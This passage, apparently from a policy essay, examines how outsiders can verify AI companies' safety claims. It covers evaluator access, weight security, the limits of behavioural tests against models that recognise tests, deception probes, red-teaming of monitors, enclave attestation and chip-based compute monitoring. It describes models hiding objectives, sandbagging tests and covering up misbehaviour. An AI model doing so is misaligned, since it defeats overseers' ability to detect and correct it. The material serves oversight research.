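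An evaluator who has seen all this may still be unable to say whether the model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that more people can argue about what it means. For now, an evaluator can confirm that a company ran a test and got a certain result, which is useful, but often can't confirm that the test was good enough.

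Evaluators may help most with honest reporting, because they can compare a company's public statements with its internal ones, as METR did with the factor of two. Their right to publish matters as much as their access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and a lot of private information, but they approved which private facts METR could disclose, so they could, at least in principle, keep bad news out. Evaluators could also ask how thoroughly a company had searched for incidents, which would make the published counts easier to compare. For example, someone with a full list of Anthropic's test records might have noticed the batch that the company overlooked in July.

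Employees can reveal things that no record shows, if they feel safe doing so. Koch (2026), who has helped AI whistleblowers, sees OpenAI's recent firings as a warning about self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. An on-site evaluator gives a worried engineer someone to tell, but an OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list has to expect that the company will hear about the conversation.

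Outsiders know least about the security of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by researchers at RAND, describes 38 ways to steal them and five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. A team of hired attackers could test whether a developer meets a given level, but publishing the details would help thieves. A company that honestly reports no thefts may have failed to notice one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts a security incident at Anthropic. The company says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and lost no weights, which may well be true, but the public has only Anthropic's account.

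Giving outside evaluators access also gives thieves more targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. If a developer shared secrets with five organizations, each with a 2% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. This risk is a good reason to let evaluators query a model without giving them its weights, and to have them work on the developer's own equipment.

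When a company says it is holding back a dangerous model, an evaluator with access to training records could confirm that a pause had begun and that the company followed its own rules in deciding to resume. No one can inspect a decision the company has not yet made, but outsiders can check who will make it, what the rules require and how similar decisions went. Beyond that, they have to rely on the company's record and incentives.

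### When a clean test proves little

Seth and Sankarapu argue that even if a model is given a thousand opportunities to deceive its user and never does, the result cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that had a hidden objective and could recognize a test would have behaved just as well.

The same reasoning applies here as to companies that imitate careful ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective would always pass the test, the chance after a pass is still 5%. If the test would catch half of such models, a pass lowers the chance to about 2.6%. The number of questions matters little if the model can recognize them all as part of a test, and Bengio and colleagues found that it was becoming more common for models to recognize tests.

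Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence for some claims. Tests are good at establishing that a model has an ability, because a model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can. They are also adequate for many limited claims, such as how often a model makes biased decisions. Claims that something is absent are harder to support. In a review of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, Seth and Sankarapu found that such claims need evidence that independent evaluators usually cannot obtain.

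The title of Seth and Sankarapu's paper overstates how much verification the law demands. SB 53, for instance, mostly requires companies to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report what they find, which a company can do without proving that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law even if no one can verify the underlying claim. Readers may mistake the published assessment for proof.

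Looking inside the model could help. A linear probe is a simple statistical test of the numbers a model computes while it works. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 responses will raise fewer than 100 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Researchers also have to train a probe on known examples of deception, so it may miss other kinds. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question, but they want developers to start giving evaluators the access to try them.

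Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that outsiders don't need to know a model's hidden objectives if safeguards would stop it from doing serious harm. People can test those safeguards by attacking them, as METR and Redwood's staff did at OpenAI. If skilled attackers with inside knowledge repeatedly fail to get past the monitoring, a model less capable than they are would probably fail too, whatever its objectives. Any successful attack shows the company what to fix.

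Records of real use can also help, because real use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. If an evaluator checks 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no attempt at sabotage, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. That is a strong result for a fault that appears at random, but the model could still attempt sabotage hundreds of times in a million tasks. A model that would attempt sabotage only when a rare opportunity arose might also make no attempt in the 3,000 tasks checked.

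This seems the best answer available. It works well while the monitoring is more capable than the model, but less well as models improve. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, in which case the records would need as much protection as the model weights. A developer's good reputation does not help much here either, because even an entirely honest developer has no reliable way to establish that its model lacks a hidden objective.

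### Stronger checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues at the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time with the company and take much of what it tells them on trust. At the highest, they check continuously and would reach the right answer even if the company were trying to deceive them. Such labels would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough audit. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would presumably rank near the bottom, because OpenAI decides what the evaluators see. The levels would not change who chooses and pays the auditor, so a company could still choose a lenient one at any level.

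Another proposal would let an evaluator prove a test result without seeing the model. Some chips can create an enclave, a sealed area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The developer puts its encrypted weights into the enclave, and the evaluator puts in the test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a certificate containing the score and digital fingerprints of the weights and the questions. Because the developer never sees the questions, it cannot train the model on them. If the product that customers use also runs in an enclave, they can check whether the fingerprint of its weights matches the one on the certificate.

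*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, describes a prototype tested on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published. Running a much larger model this way would be harder. Researchers have broken into enclaves by tampering with the hardware, and a developer that owns the computers is in a good position to do the same. Even a perfect enclave would certify only that a particular model got a particular score, not that the questions were good or that the model hadn't recognized them as a test.

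Monitoring computing power could help with the fourth task, because training a leading model takes too many chips to hide easily. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of that size would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check the record. If a developer that had promised to pause were secretly training on 5% of its chips, inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used for the secret training. That is higher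 than the 80% detection rate at which the two distrustful rivals in the earlier example could agree to pause together.

The inspectors would need a complete list of the company's chips, including any rented abroad, and the chips would have to keep reliable records. The inspectors would also need a way to tell training from ordinary use. The two can look much the same from outside a data centre, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for paying customers. Unless someone could examine what the chips were doing, a company could claim to have paused training but continue it while reporting it as customer service.
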